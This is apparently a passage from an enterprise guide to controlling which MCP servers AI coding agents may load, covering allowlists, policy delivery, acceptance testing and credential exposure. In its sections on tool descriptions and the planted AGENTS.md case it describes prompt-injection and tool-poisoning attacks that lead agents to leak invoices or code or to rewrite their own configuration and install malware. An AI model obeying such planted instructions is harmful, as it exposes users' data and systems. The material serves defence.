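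Cursor, by contrast, allows wildcards in commands. According to its *Model and Integration Management*, Cursor joins the command and its arguments with spaces and compares the result with a pattern in which `*` stands for any text. The machine usually turns `npx` into a full path, such as `/opt/homebrew/bin/npx`, so Cursor suggests starting the pattern with a wildcard, as in `*npx -y @acme/mcp-tool@latest`. This works on every laptop, but it also matches a program called `npx` in any other folder, including one inside a repository. If all company laptops have the program in the same place, the full path is the better rule.

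Cursor also has a similarly named list, `mcpAllowlist` in `permissions.json`, but it controls which tools run automatically. Its entries take the form `server:tool`, where `server` is the server's name. An administrator who fills in that list and leaves the dashboard's list of approved commands and URLs empty is again relying on server names.

Matching a server by name can be safe if the agent discards the rest of the user's definition, as Gemini CLI does. Google's *Enterprise Admin Controls* describes a preview feature in which a server is active only if its name appears in both the administrator's list and the user's configuration. Gemini CLI then takes the URL and connection type from the administrator's entry and clears the user's command, arguments and environment values. If a repository names its own program `internal-corp-tool`, Gemini CLI connects to the administrator's server of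 that name instead. However, the list can hold only remote servers.

A settings file on the machine can't replace this control. Google's *Gemini CLI for the enterprise* explains that Gemini CLI merges server definitions from system, user and project files, so defining the approved servers in the system file doesn't remove any others.

Google is moving many Gemini CLI users to its successor, Antigravity. Google's *An important update* set 18 June 2026 as the date Gemini CLI would stop serving free and consumer accounts, while companies with Standard or Enterprise licences kept access. Antigravity's allowlist accepts local servers. In Google Cloud's *Configure AI developer tools settings*, each local entry has an `id` and, optionally, a command and arguments that override the user's own. Administrators should fill in both, because an entry with only an `id` leaves the user's command unchanged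 and so works only as a name rule.

### When several policies apply, or none does

A large company may have one policy for everyone, another on certain machines and a third for one department. Copilot permits a server only if it passes every policy that contains an allowlist. If the company-wide policy allows the documentation and ticket servers, and a policy on the designers' laptops allows the documentation and design servers, Copilot permits only the documentation server on those laptops. It blocks a server if any policy's denylist blocks it, even if other policies allow it.

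Claude Code merges allowlists from different settings levels unless the lock is on. With the lock on, versions 2.1.273 and later use only the managed allowlist from the highest-ranked administrator source that has one. Codex checks its sources in a fixed order and takes each field from the first source that sets it, even if the value is an empty list.

When GitHub made Copilot's allowlists generally available in August 2026, its *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* stated that policies "fail closed", meaning that Copilot blocks servers when a policy is malformed or Copilot can't verify it. This is the right choice for security, but a stray comma can then block every developer's servers, so policy changes should go to a few test machines first.

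Copilot's cloud agent applies the lists to servers in user and repository settings, but not to those in a repository's custom agent profiles, which are files that define specialised agents. Anyone who can change the repository can change those profiles, so GitHub advises using the cloud agent's firewall to block the domains such servers need. GitHub also exempts Copilot's built-in servers from deny rules, so a denylist can't turn them off.

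VS Code can run Claude and Codex agents as well as Copilot, but those agents cannot enforce Copilot's managed settings, so VS Code disables them by default wherever the settings apply. Since version 1.147, an administrator can re-enable these agents, but their sessions then run without Copilot's MCP rules. A company that wants MCP rules for all the agents it runs needs a separate policy for each one. Antigravity has a similar gap in Android Studio and JetBrains editors, which can add their own MCP tools that Google's controls don't cover.

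VS Code also has a registry, a catalogue from which developers install servers. Since version 1.145, the allowlist overrides the registry for servers that the editor manages. A server in the registry but not on the allowlist is blocked, and one on the allowlist loads even if it isn't in the registry.

### Strict rules and the work of maintaining them

Exact command rules are the strongest available option for local servers, but they break often. When version 2.5.0 of the ticket server in the example policy comes out, an administrator has to add an entry for it, wait for each team to update its repositories, and then delete the entry for 2.4.1. Windows may need a different command, since GitHub's sample policy starts one server through `cmd /c`. With two platforms and two versions in use, one server needs four entries.

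If the administrator deletes the old entry too early, Claude Code drops the server from its list without a warning or any mention of policy. The developer sees that the agent can no longer read tickets and may spend an afternoon reinstalling things. Telling developers about the change in advance takes much less time.

Wildcards reduce this work by leaving part of the decision to the package's publisher. Cursor's pattern `*npx -y @acme/*` needs no change when Acme releases a new version or a new server, because it already approves anything Acme publishes under that name. It would also approve a package from someone who had stolen Acme's publishing login. Cursor partly makes up for this with limits on each approved server, including which tools it offers and, for a local server, which network destinations it can reach.

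Amp's *MCP Registry Allowlist* describes another arrangement, in which the machine that starts a server checks it against a registry of approved servers. The organisation maintains one catalogue instead of command patterns. But if a machine can't reach the registry, for example during an outage, Amp blocks every server that the machine would start.

For local servers, the best compromise is usually a fixed path. The organisation installs the server at a path such as `/usr/local/bin/company-mcp-server` and approves that path with no arguments. New versions replace the file, so the rule stays the same. This also suits Codex, where the documented rule can't check arguments. Developers must not be able to write to the folder, and somebody has to install the program on every machine, so this is worth doing for the handful of servers that most teams use. A fixed path doesn't close the gap with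 environment values in Claude Code, so a server with access to anything sensitive belongs in `managed-mcp.json`.

Allowlist rules for remote servers need far less upkeep, because a vendor can release new versions for years without changing the URL. However, the rule will also keep matching whatever the vendor puts at that URL.

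## Deciding which MCP servers to approve

An allowlist entry lets every developer in a company run someone else's code or send data to someone else's machine. The matching rules only check that a server matches an entry on the list, so someone still has to decide whether the server belongs there and review that decision when it changes.

### The postmark-mcp package

`postmark-mcp` was an npm package that let an agent send email through Postmark, an email delivery service for companies. In September 2025 the security company Koi found that the package was copying every message to its publisher.

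Koi reports that fifteen versions of the Postmark-MCP package worked properly and that developers recommended it to their teams. Version 1.0.16 then added a single line that blind-copied each email to an outside address. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, that version came out on 17 September. A public malware record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), followed on 26 September.

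The publisher had no connection with Postmark, but had copied the code from the company's official GitHub repository and released it on npm under the same name. Postmark later said that it had not published its own server on npm, and told customers to avoid any package not listed in its documentation.

Koi's damage estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day is a guess that assumes a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. ThaiCERT gives a total of just over 1,643 downloads, which is only slightly more than Koi's figure for one week.

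A reviewer who looked for the package in Postmark's documentation would have rejected it. Reading the code of the first fifteen versions would have found nothing harmful, but pinning the version at 1.0.15 would have kept the harmful release off company machines. Limits on network destinations would probably not have helped, because Postmark itself delivered the copy as part of an ordinary message.

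After Koi made contact, the publisher deleted the package from npm. Copies already installed kept working, so an organisation also needs to know who runs which server.

### What to establish before approving

The record of a review can fit on one page. For the ticket server in the earlier example policy, it might look like this.

| Question | Answer for the ticket server |
|---|---|
| Who publishes it? | The ticket system's vendor, whose documentation links to the package |
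| What runs, or which address receives data? | `npx -y @example/tickets@2.4.1`, a local server |
| Which tools does it offer? | Search, read and comment; the delete tool stays off |
| Which credential does it need? | A token for one project that can read and comment |
| What untrusted text does it return? | Ticket text, which customers write |
| Who owns the entry, and until when? | The support tools team, until 1 March 2027 or the next version |

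To identify the publisher, the reviewer should follow the link in the vendor's documentation, because a search on npm can lead to an impostor. GitHub stars are a poor substitute for this check. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), a census of the official MCP registry, found no correlation between a server's stars and the number of problems in its code. The most popular tenth of servers had serious problems somewhat less often than the least popular tenth, but there was no clear pattern in between.

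For a local server, the reviewer should read the package that npm delivers, since it can differ from the public repository. The reviewer usually can't see a remote server's code, so the decision depends on who runs the server and how it handles logins. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 servers on the open internet in July 2026 and found that 91.8% did not use OAuth, the standard sign-in method that issues limited, revocable tokens. Many were probably experiments, because 41.6% of Padilla's confirmed servers disappeared within three days. Servers run by established vendors may use OAuth much more often.

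The reviewer should get the list of tools from the running server, not its README. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server to return different tools to different logins, so the reviewer should connect with an ordinary developer's permissions. Servers can also label tools, for example as read-only, but under the specification, agents should not trust such labels unless they trust the server. Tool descriptions seldom help either. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found security information in only 7% of the descriptions of 1,856 tools.

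Reviewers should expect to turn some tools off. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis by Stein in which the share of tool use involving tools that change something grew from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

Tools that look harmless one at a time can be unsafe together, for example when one tool's output gets past another tool's checks. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. Their system produced 27,123 reports, 31% of which involved such combinations within a single server. They tested 150 reports by hand and confirmed 124, including 19 of the 20 about combinations.

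The credential should grant only the permissions the approved tools need. If developers only read and comment on tickets, a token that can also delete projects adds risk without benefit.

Untrusted text can contain prompt injections, and the harm they can do depends on which other servers the agent can use. If an agent reads customer tickets, has access to private code and can post to an outside service, an instruction hidden in a ticket could make it post the code there. Two servers that are acceptable separately may therefore need to be approved for different groups of users.

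Microsoft (2026) recommends documenting an owner for every third-party server before using it in production. A renewal date helps catch servers that nobody maintains any more. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), based on 8,401 valid projects from six marketplaces, classed over half of projects as low-value or abandoned.

### Package launchers and fixed versions

A rule that approves `npx -y @example/tickets`, with no version, approves every release of that package, including future ones. `npx` selects the release when the agent starts the server. It may reuse a copy already on the machine, so two developers with the same server definition can run different code without knowing it.

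*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined public GitHub repositories that contain agent configuration. Of the 1,063 that configured MCP servers, 24.5% named at least one package without specifying a version. The search favoured repositories that advertise agent tooling, so private company code may differ.

There are four usual remedies, and the stronger ones take more work.

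| Remedy | What can still change | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | The other packages that the server depends on | A new rule for each release |
| Internal package mirror | Anything that machines fetch from elsewhere | Running the mirror and admitting new releases |
| Container image by digest | Code that the server downloads while running | A new image and rule for each security fix |
| Building from source | Dependencies, unless the build fixes them too | Building, testing and distributing every version |

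Reviewers should at least require a fixed version of the server. npm does not let publishers replace a release under the same version number, but most packages accept a range of versions for each dependency, so a fresh installation can bring in newer code. Kapner and colleagues note that controlling dependency versions requires a lockfile, which records the exact version of every dependency, or an equivalent list.

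A mirror is a private copy of the packages a company permits, and it can delay new releases. A two-week delay would have kept out version 1.0.16 of `postmark-mcp`, whose malware record appeared nine days after its release. The delay also holds back security fixes, so someone must be able to admit urgent ones early. npm can take its download address from project files and environment variables, which a repository can supply, so the company should block the public registry on the network as well as configure npm to use the mirror.

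A container image packages a server with its dependencies, and its digest is a hash of the contents. A publisher can move a tag such as `latest` to a different image, but a digest always refers to the same one. A rule that matches the exact command can also enforce the digest, because the digest appears among the command's arguments. However, an image approved by digest keeps its flaws until somebody replaces it.

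Building from source ensures that developers run the same code a reviewer read. A company that built Postmark's server from the official repository would not have received the added line. Few companies will want to build every server from source, but it is reasonable for a server that holds a production credential. For the rest, a pinned version from an internal mirror is usually enough.

### Tool descriptions that change after approval

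The model reads tool descriptions, so they work like part of the agent's instructions. A local server's descriptions normally come with its package, so pinning the package version also keeps the descriptions from changing. A remote server's operator can rewrite its descriptions without changing the URL that the allowlist checks.

Microsoft's incident responders describe how an attacker could use this against a finance team's agent. The team approves a third-party server that checks bank details on invoices, without a separate security review. The server's developer later changes the tool's description but not its name or summary. The new text leads the agent to collect unpaid invoices and include them in a routine request to the server. The analyst receives a plausible answer, and the agent never exceeds its permissions. Microsoft recommends reviewing a changed description as carefully as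 a change to the agent's own standing instructions.

Most agents don't ask the user again after such a change, and a hostile operator can leave out the announcement that the protocol asks for. An organisation can detect changes by saving the approved tool list, including descriptions and input formats, and comparing its hash with the current list's hash, for example in a daily scheduled job. However, a hostile server could return the old list to the job's login and a new one to developers, so it is safer to check the list that each agent receives.

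Scanning for suspicious wording works much less well. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's MCP scanner in offline mode on 1,907 sessions. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the sessions with a tampered server, and its false-alarm rate was 16.3%, so its alerts were no better than chance. It missed reworded instructions and changes made only to a server's code.

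Comparing hashes of the tool list also misses changes in code. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sent the same test requests to 59 tools on 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to respond differently even though their versions were fixed, and three of the seven did so after a reinstallation. Repeating test requests can reveal such changes, but not a server that answers normally while sending data elsewhere, as `postmark-mcp` did.

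### How often public servers change

Kraishan's census covered all 21,643 servers in the official registry in August 2026 and scanned the code of 14,353. The scanner found a high-severity problem in 11.1% of these. Kraishan checked 294 of its findings by hand, judged 56% of them real, and corrected the estimate to about 7.6%. Most of the serious cases were servers that accept network connections without proper authentication.

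Kraishan's scan found no hidden instructions in tool descriptions. An earlier study of 1,899 servers found tool poisoning in 5.5% of them, according to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026). The true rate remains uncertain because the two studies used different detectors, and Kraishan's would miss disguised instructions. Carelessness seems far more common than deliberate attacks.

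Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed what they advertised while keeping the same identifiers, though much of this was reworded descriptions. More seriously, 370 servers (4.2%) moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan expects that most of these were routine migrations, but the registry doesn't show whether a move was a migration or a takeover. An allowlist rule that specifies the old hostname blocks the new address until someone reviews it, whereas a rule based on the server's name lets it through.

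*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed 19,099 servers in the same registry for 89 days and found that three-quarters of those with enough observations never changed. The servers that changed in Kraishan's census make up 21% of the whole registry, so the two results are closer than they seem.

Bharti also tested whether reviewers could focus on the servers that had changed most. Rechecking the top 5% would have caught only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Bharti recommends a new review whenever a description's hash changes, plus a regular check of every server. A company with thirty approved servers can easily check them all. The study covered the registry's short summaries, not the tool descriptions that models read, but the advice suits both.

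### Registry, allowlist and gateway

A registry is a catalogue people install servers from. An allowlist limits which servers an agent may load. A gateway is a proxy between agents and servers that receives each tool call. Problems arise when a company relies on one for another's function.

GitHub lets a company host its own registry of MCP servers and restrict Copilot to those servers. GitHub considers this weaker than an allowlist in managed settings, because it matches servers only by name or ID and users can bypass it by editing configuration files. The feature is in public preview, and GitHub is not prioritising its development.

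Since version 1.145, VS Code has followed the managed allowlist over the registry when a company has both. Microsoft adds that an empty allowlist blocks every server, even those in the registry. Deleting the allowlist restores the previous access rule, which may again permit anything in the registry. Deny rules and the setting that turns MCP off override the allowlist. This order of precedence applies only to servers that the editor manages, not to those belonging to an Agent Host, the process that runs agent sessions, so administrators should test it in the kind of session their developers use.

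With a gateway, the developer's agent connects to one company URL, and the gateway connects to the approved servers. The gateway can hide tools that the reviewer turned off, reject a tool list that differs from the approved copy, and log every call. The July 2026 protocol lets servers mark parameters, such as a region, that agents then copy into request headers, so a proxy can filter on them without reading the whole message. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defences, covers several products in this area, including MCP-Gateway from Lasso Security.

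A gateway controls only the traffic that passes through it, so the allowlist has to block every other route. In Claude Code, a locked allowlist whose only entry is the gateway's URL blocks those routes, as well as the local servers that users and repositories define. Any local servers the company does permit can read files and open network connections without a tool call. The gateway also needs to be protected like a production system, because it may hold logins for everything behind it and an outage cuts off every server.

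### Running the approval process

A small fixed set of servers works well when most developers need the same few systems. Administrators can install five or ten through `managed-mcp.json`, review each new version properly and block the rest. A team with an unusual database probably won't have a server for it.

An approved catalogue gives teams more choice but requires many reviews. Fifty servers with monthly releases mean fifty reviews a month, and before long somebody will approve releases without reading them. A request process limits the list to servers that people have asked for, but it can be slow.

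Slow approval can be riskier for a company than quick approval. A developer who has waited three weeks for an MCP server for the ticket system may paste a personal token into the terminal and have the agent call that system directly. No MCP rule applies to that command, and the token probably has wider permissions than a reviewer would have given the server. Koi also describes developers adopting MCP servers that aren't in any inventory and haven't been through the company's vendor checks.

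For most organisations, a small fixed set of approved servers plus a request process with a deadline probably works best. Reviewers could answer a request within two working days if the server comes from a vendor that already holds the company's data, has read-only tools and uses a narrow token. They need longer for a server that reads public text or can change production systems, but the developer can meanwhile try it with test data in a disposable environment. If several teams ask for the same server, it belongs in the fixed set. A server that nobody claims at its renewal date should come off the allowlist.

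## Delivering the policy and checking that it is in force

An allowlist protects only the machines where an agent applies it. A correct policy may never reach a laptop, or a higher-ranking policy may override it. A missing bracket can invalidate the whole file. In several of these cases, the agent starts as usual and loads every MCP server it finds.

### Console, device management or file

An administrator can write Claude Code's managed settings in Anthropic's admin console, push them to each device with management software such as Jamf or Intune, or place a `managed-settings.json` file in a system folder. The table compares these three methods as of November 2026.

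| | Admin console | Device management | Protected file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | On an unmanaged machine, a developer can bypass it without administrator rights | Needs administrator rights, and the software can restore the policy on a schedule | Needs administrator rights, if the folder's permissions are correct |
| Offline | Claude Code uses its last saved copy | The policy is already on the machine | The policy is already on the machine |
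| First launch | The session may open before the policy arrives | Applies from the start | Applies from the start |
| History of changes | Audit log with the account, the device, and references to old and new values | Whatever the management software records | Whatever the deployment tool records |

The console is the easiest channel to set up, but also the easiest to get around. Anthropic calls it "a client-side control, not a security boundary". Claude Code saves a copy of the console policy in the developer's home folder. In September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings*, an edited copy applied at startup and stayed in effect until the next successful fetch. If someone deleted the copy, Claude Code behaved as it does on a first launch.

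Developers can also lose the console policy by accident. Claude Code skips it if an environment variable in the developer's shell selects another model provider, such as Amazon Bedrock, or sends requests to an address other than Anthropic's. A developer who set such a variable for one project and never removed it may still be working without the policy.

On a first launch, a developer who signs in at startup waits up to five seconds for the policy. If it hasn't arrived by then, the session opens without it, and the restrictions take effect when they arrive. If the fetch fails, Claude Code shows a warning and continues without the console policy. The setting `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` makes it exit instead. This setting protects the first launch only if it is already on the machine, so it belongs in the device-management profile or the file. With it on, nobody can start Claude Code while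 `api.anthropic.com` is unreachable.

Companies that already manage their laptops should deliver the MCP policy through the same management system. Most will also need to deliver it through the console, because sessions in Anthropic's cloud can't read files on a laptop.

Copilot has the same three channels, but its server-managed policy is a file in the company's `.github-private` repository, so every change has an author and a date, and the company can require a reviewer. GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* recommends this channel for its audit history and recommends device management for giving different groups of machines different policies.

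GitHub's descriptions of offline behaviour are hard to reconcile. In July 2026, that guide described clients loading managed settings locally at startup, even with no network. GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026), from the same month, describes a policy that Copilot fetches at each sign-in and keeps in memory. Starting Copilot with the network off would show which description fits a given version.

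### Two policies on one machine

By default, Claude Code takes its policy from the highest-ranked source that sets anything, and ignores most of what the others contain. The console ranks first, then device management, then the file. If an administrator installs an MCP allowlist as a file and a colleague later uses the console to set a default model for everyone, the new setting can therefore switch off the allowlist. Claude Code shows no warning that it skipped the file.

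Version 2.1.273 reduced this risk for files that also contain the lock, `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`, because Claude Code can take both the lock and the allowlist from a source it otherwise skips. Without the lock, the console's model setting would still cause Claude Code to ignore the file's allowlist. The simplest approach is to put the same MCP keys in every channel the company uses.

Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* recommends running `/status` inside Claude Code to see which source of managed settings it chose. Since version 2.1.242, the output also has a "Skipped sources" line, which distinguishes a policy that was overridden by another source from one that never arrived. The command `claude doctor` reports whether the fetch from the console succeeded and which entries Claude Code discarded as invalid.

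Copilot ranks its sources differently, with device management above the server, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings reference*. That ranking doesn't apply to its MCP lists, because an MCP server has to pass every policy, as described earlier. The exception is that in server-managed deployments, an administrator can mark either MCP list as overridable, and teams can then define their own. A company that wants one list for everybody should not mark its lists as overridable.

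### A fixed set or a filter

In one of Claude Code's two designs for controlling MCP servers, the administrator supplies a fixed set in `managed-mcp.json`, and Claude Code ignores servers from developers, repositories and plugins. If a developer on a workstation passes extra servers on the command line, Claude Code exits at startup. The file also turns off browser control in terminal sessions, along with the connectors that Claude Code fetches from claude.ai (hosted links to services such as Slack), unless the administrator allows them separately. A file with an empty server list disables MCP almost entirely.

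The other design is the filter described earlier, which applies an allowlist and a denylist to the servers that developers and repositories define.

The fixed set is stricter but takes more work to deploy. The console can't deliver `managed-mcp.json`, so administrators need another way to write it to a system folder on every machine. Giving finance and engineering different servers requires two versions of the file. Every user of the machine can read the file, so it must not contain keys. Version 2.1.259 added an intermediate option, the `managedMcpServers` setting, which the console can deliver. It gives everyone a set of remote servers without removing their own.

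For the small fixed set recommended in the previous section, `managed-mcp.json` is the better choice if the company manages its machines.

A filter needs the lock because Claude Code otherwise merges in developers' own allowlists. A developer can add a server's URL to the allowlist in `~/.claude/settings.json`, and the server will load while the administrator's file still looks correct. A similarly named setting, `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, locks only the permission rules, so setting it alone still lets developers add to the MCP allowlist.

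### A planted file that changed the agent's configuration

Coding agents run as the developer, so they can edit user-level configuration just as the developer can. In Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet describe a case from a customer's machine. A coding agent running in the Downloads folder tried to install a known malicious npm package. It was following an `AGENTS.md` file in that folder, an instruction file that Codex reads at startup. Nobody at the company had put the file there, and how it arrived is unknown. Weizman and Samet showed that a web page can save such a file to Downloads without the user clicking anything.

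The planted instructions led the agent to rewrite its own configuration. Forever's software stopped the installation before any code ran, and the researchers later reproduced the attack in both Codex and Claude Code. They don't expect a patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed.

User-level configuration is a good target for attackers because it outlasts the session. The planted file affects an agent started in Downloads, but an MCP server that the agent adds to the user's configuration would load in every later session, in every project, and people reviewing a repository would not find it.

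Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, and KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) points out that nobody has independently checked its figures. One figure is also unclear, because the report first gives half as the share of companies where employees run these agents, and then as the share of customers who run one inside the Downloads folder. The attack is more convincing than the estimate of how many people are exposed to it.

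If an agent adds an MCP server, a locked allowlist makes Claude Code refuse it unless it matches an entry. Without the lock, the agent could also add an entry that approves the server. With a fixed set of servers, Claude Code ignores the added one. Neither design stops an agent from installing a package through the shell, so the sandbox has to prevent that.

### What the policy does not reach

Some servers and sessions stay outside Claude Code's MCP policy even when delivery works perfectly.

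| Outside the policy | What an administrator can use instead |
|---|---|
| Servers that a host application registers inside its own process | The host application's own settings, or a rule on which applications staff may install |
| Built-in servers, such as browser control and the link to a running editor | A denylist entry, since these skip only the allowlist |
| Connectors that the Claude desktop app delivers | The organisation's claude.ai settings |
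| Cowork sessions in the desktop app, which never fetch the console policy | Device management or a file, unless the session runs in a full virtual machine |
| Sessions signed in to an account outside the organisation, which receive no console policy | Device management or a file, plus network rules on which organisations' logins may connect |
| Modified copies of Claude Code, and versions too old to read the policy | Control over which software runs on the machine |
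| Other agents | A separate policy for each one |

The last row shows the largest gap. Managed settings for Claude Code have no effect on Codex or on a script that calls a model directly. Some clients have no managed settings, so a company can only allow them without a policy or keep them off its machines.

Support can also differ between clients of one product. When GitHub released Copilot's MCP allowlists in August 2026, they applied in the Copilot app, Copilot CLI and VS Code. Visual Studio wasn't among the clients listed, and GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025) had described it as showing the company's registry without enforcing it. Snowflake's *Managed settings* documents a similar difference in CoCo, Snowflake's coding agent. Its desktop app and command-line tool share a policy format, but the desktop app reads the rule on permitted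 accounts and doesn't enforce it. An administrator therefore has to test each client, even when they all use the same policy file.

### How a blocked server looks to the developer

Claude Code removes a blocked server from its list without a message. *Fix* (Bughiu, 2026) compared this behavior with that of three other clients in August 2026.

| Client | What the developer sees |
|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.251 | The server is missing, with no warning or log entry |
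| Copilot CLI 1.0.65 | A notice at startup that names the blocked servers |
| VS Code | The server is still listed but disabled, and the setting reads "Managed by your organization" |
| Cursor | The server doesn't run, and Bughiu found no documented message |

Anthropic confirms the first row, but the Cursor row needs a qualification. In the forum post *Cursor Enterprise Settings*, a user of version 1.5.5 reported that every server was marked "Blocked by admin", so at least one version of Cursor did display a message.

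In Claude Code, the developer can find out why a server is missing by trying to add it again with `claude mcp add`. Unlike the startup check, this command shows why a server was refused, and the message is worded differently for each mechanism.

| Part of the message | What caused the refusal |
|---|---|
| "has exclusive control over MCP servers" | A `managed-mcp.json` file is on the machine |
| "explicitly blocked by enterprise policy" | The server matches a denylist entry |
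| "not allowed by enterprise policy" | An allowlist exists and the server matches nothing on it |

The developer's own settings can also cause the second message, because denylists merge from every level. The developer may have added the entry months ago and forgotten it. Bughiu suggests searching one's own settings before writing to the administrator.

### An acceptance test

This test takes perhaps half an hour on a spare machine, using an account with an ordinary developer's rights. Only step 5 needs an administrator.

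1. List the loaded servers with `claude mcp list` and compare them with the approved set. Check the source of the policy in `/status`.
2. Try to add a forbidden server with `claude mcp add --transport http test https://example.com/mcp`. The address needn't belong to a real server, because Claude Code checks the policy before it contacts anything.
3. Read the refusal and confirm that it comes from the mechanism the company meant to use. If the command succeeds, the policy isn't in force, and the test entry has to come off again with `claude mcp remove test`.
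4. If the company uses the filter, add `https://example.com/*` to the allowlist in the test account's own settings, and repeat step 2. A server that now gets through means that the lock is off.
5. Break the policy file on purpose, restart, and repeat step 2. Do this once with a wrong value and once with a missing bracket.

Claude Code handles the two errors in step 5 differently. If `allowedMcpServers` has an invalid value, such as a word where a list should be, Claude Code treats the allowlist as empty and blocks every server that needs an entry. It treats an invalid lock as on. It drops an invalid denylist with a warning, which is less safe. But if the file isn't valid JSON because a bracket is missing, Claude Code reports the error, ignores the whole file and reads its other sources. If none of them contains an allowlist, every server loads.

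Claude Code fails closed when a rule is badly written but fails open when the policy file itself is badly written. Copilot blocks servers when it can't verify the policy. If the policy file for Snowflake's CoCo Desktop is malformed or unreadable, the app enters a restricted mode and shows a banner.

Failing closed can also interrupt people's work. In the Cursor forum report, all the user's servers stopped working even though the user had changed nothing. The app had failed to decode the team's settings because they contained a key it didn't recognise. For a company this is still the better failure, because people complain about it within minutes.

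Administrators who deliver Claude Code's policy as a file can reduce the risk by running `claude doctor` on a test machine before each rollout. They can also put the MCP rules in a separate file in the `managed-settings.d` folder, next to the main policy file. A typing error in another team's file should then not affect the MCP rules. But Claude Code combines lists from all these files, so any team that can write to the folder can add to the allowlist.

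The console needs a separate test. Its editor warns about invalid settings but still lets an administrator save them. An administrator can test an outage by deleting the saved copy of the policy on the spare machine, blocking `api.anthropic.com`, and starting Claude Code. Claude Code should exit if `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` is set on the machine. Otherwise, it should open with a warning that no console policy applies.

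### Upgrades that change enforcement

A policy that passes the test in one version may behave differently in the next. Anthropic has twice changed which servers in `managed-mcp.json` must match the allowlist.

| Claude Code version | Servers in `managed-mcp.json` that need an allowlist entry |
|---|---|
| Before 2.1.259 | All of them, whenever an allowlist exists |
| From 2.1.259 | Those that use a variable anywhere in their definition |
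| From 2.1.305 | Those that use a variable outside the `env` block |

Suppose a company installs the same `managed-mcp.json` everywhere. The file includes a server for the payroll database, which the company blocks for most staff by leaving it off their allowlist. This works in version 2.1.258. After the upgrade to 2.1.259, the payroll server loads on everyone's next launch, with no prompt or notice, even though neither policy file has changed. If the server's definition passes a token through a variable in the `env` block, this happens at 2.1.305 instead.

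The change is reasonable in itself, since an administrator who adds a server to the file normally wants it to run. Besides adding the denylist entry mentioned earlier, the company could install a different file for each group before upgrading.

Claude Code clients older than 2.1.259 ignore `managedMcpServers`, and those older than 2.1.273 don't look for the lock across all sources. `requiredMinimumVersion` stops outdated copies from starting, but it doesn't end sessions already open. Anthropic also made it fail open so that a mistake in the setting can't lock everybody out. Companies that control when Claude Code updates should run the acceptance test on each new version before releasing it to staff.

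### Logging which servers people use

Claude Code can export usage records through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for logs and metrics. An administrator can set `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1` in the managed settings to include the names of the MCP servers and tools that people use. If the console also delivers the address that receives the records, developers in interactive sessions have to approve it first.

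Tool call records help identify approved servers that nobody uses and unfamiliar server names. They are weaker evidence that the policy works. A record for `github` doesn't show which program ran, and a hostile local server may do damage without receiving a tool call, and so leave no record.

Missing records may be more informative. If the managed settings turn logging on, a machine that hasn't received them probably sends no logs. A developer whose account shows regular use but whose machine never appears in the logs is a good person to ask for the output of `/status`.

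Claude Code can also run a `ConfigChange` hook when someone edits a settings file on the machine, including `managed-settings.json`. The hook can log but not block changes to the managed file, and it doesn't run when a new policy arrives from the console or through device management. The administrator has to use Anthropic's audit log for console changes.

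## Finding and reducing the credentials an agent can use

A laptop can pass the whole acceptance test and still have a production cloud key in its home folder, where an approved agent can use it. Isolation alone may not prevent this. NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes research on the identities that software uses, points out that a sandboxed agent with a valid GitHub or cloud login can merge code or deploy infrastructure without escaping the sandbox. The first step is therefore to list the credentials the agent could use.

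### What a process can reach on a developer's machine

| Credential | How a process uses it | If the developer deletes the file |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Inherits a copy from the program that started it | Open shells and running programs keep their copies |
| Key files, such as `~/.aws/credentials`, `~/.ssh` and `.env` | Reads them | Other copies on the machine still work |
| Tokens in repository and MCP configuration | Reads the file, or receives the value when it starts | Git history and other people's clones keep them |
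| Logins of command-line tools, such as `gh` | Runs the tool, reads its file or searches its memory | A copied token works until it expires or someone revokes it |
| Operating system keychain | Asks the keychain service, which is usually unlocked while the developer is logged in | Deleting key files elsewhere has no effect on it |
| SSH agent socket | Asks the SSH agent to sign a login | Keys already in the SSH agent's memory still work |
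| Browser sessions | Copies cookies from the browser's profile, or controls the browser | The website may accept a copied cookie until the session ends |
| Container engine socket | Asks the engine to start a container with the host's disk attached | There is no key to delete |
| Cloud metadata address | Sends a web request from a cloud machine | There is no key to delete, and the address issues new credentials on request |

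Searching the disk for keys would miss several of these. One example is an SSH agent, a background program, unrelated to AI agents, that holds unlocked private keys in memory. Other programs reach it through a socket, a local connection point. They can't copy a key out of it, but they can use it to log in to servers as the developer while it is running.

The container engine's socket can give an agent more access than any key on the list. In a standard Docker installation on Linux, the engine runs as root, so a process that can reach the socket can read the whole disk. On cloud workstations and runners, any process can usually get the machine's own cloud login from the metadata address. macOS may ask the user before giving a password stored in the keychain to a new program, while many Linux desktops give stored passwords to any program in the session.

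Developers can make most of the list in half an hour. In Bash, `compgen -e` prints the names of exported variables without their values, and `ssh-add -l` lists the keys in the SSH agent. For each item, they should note what it can do, when it expires and what still needs it. It's better not to give this job to the coding agent, because anything it reads goes into the conversation and on to the model's provider.

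### How many credentials there are

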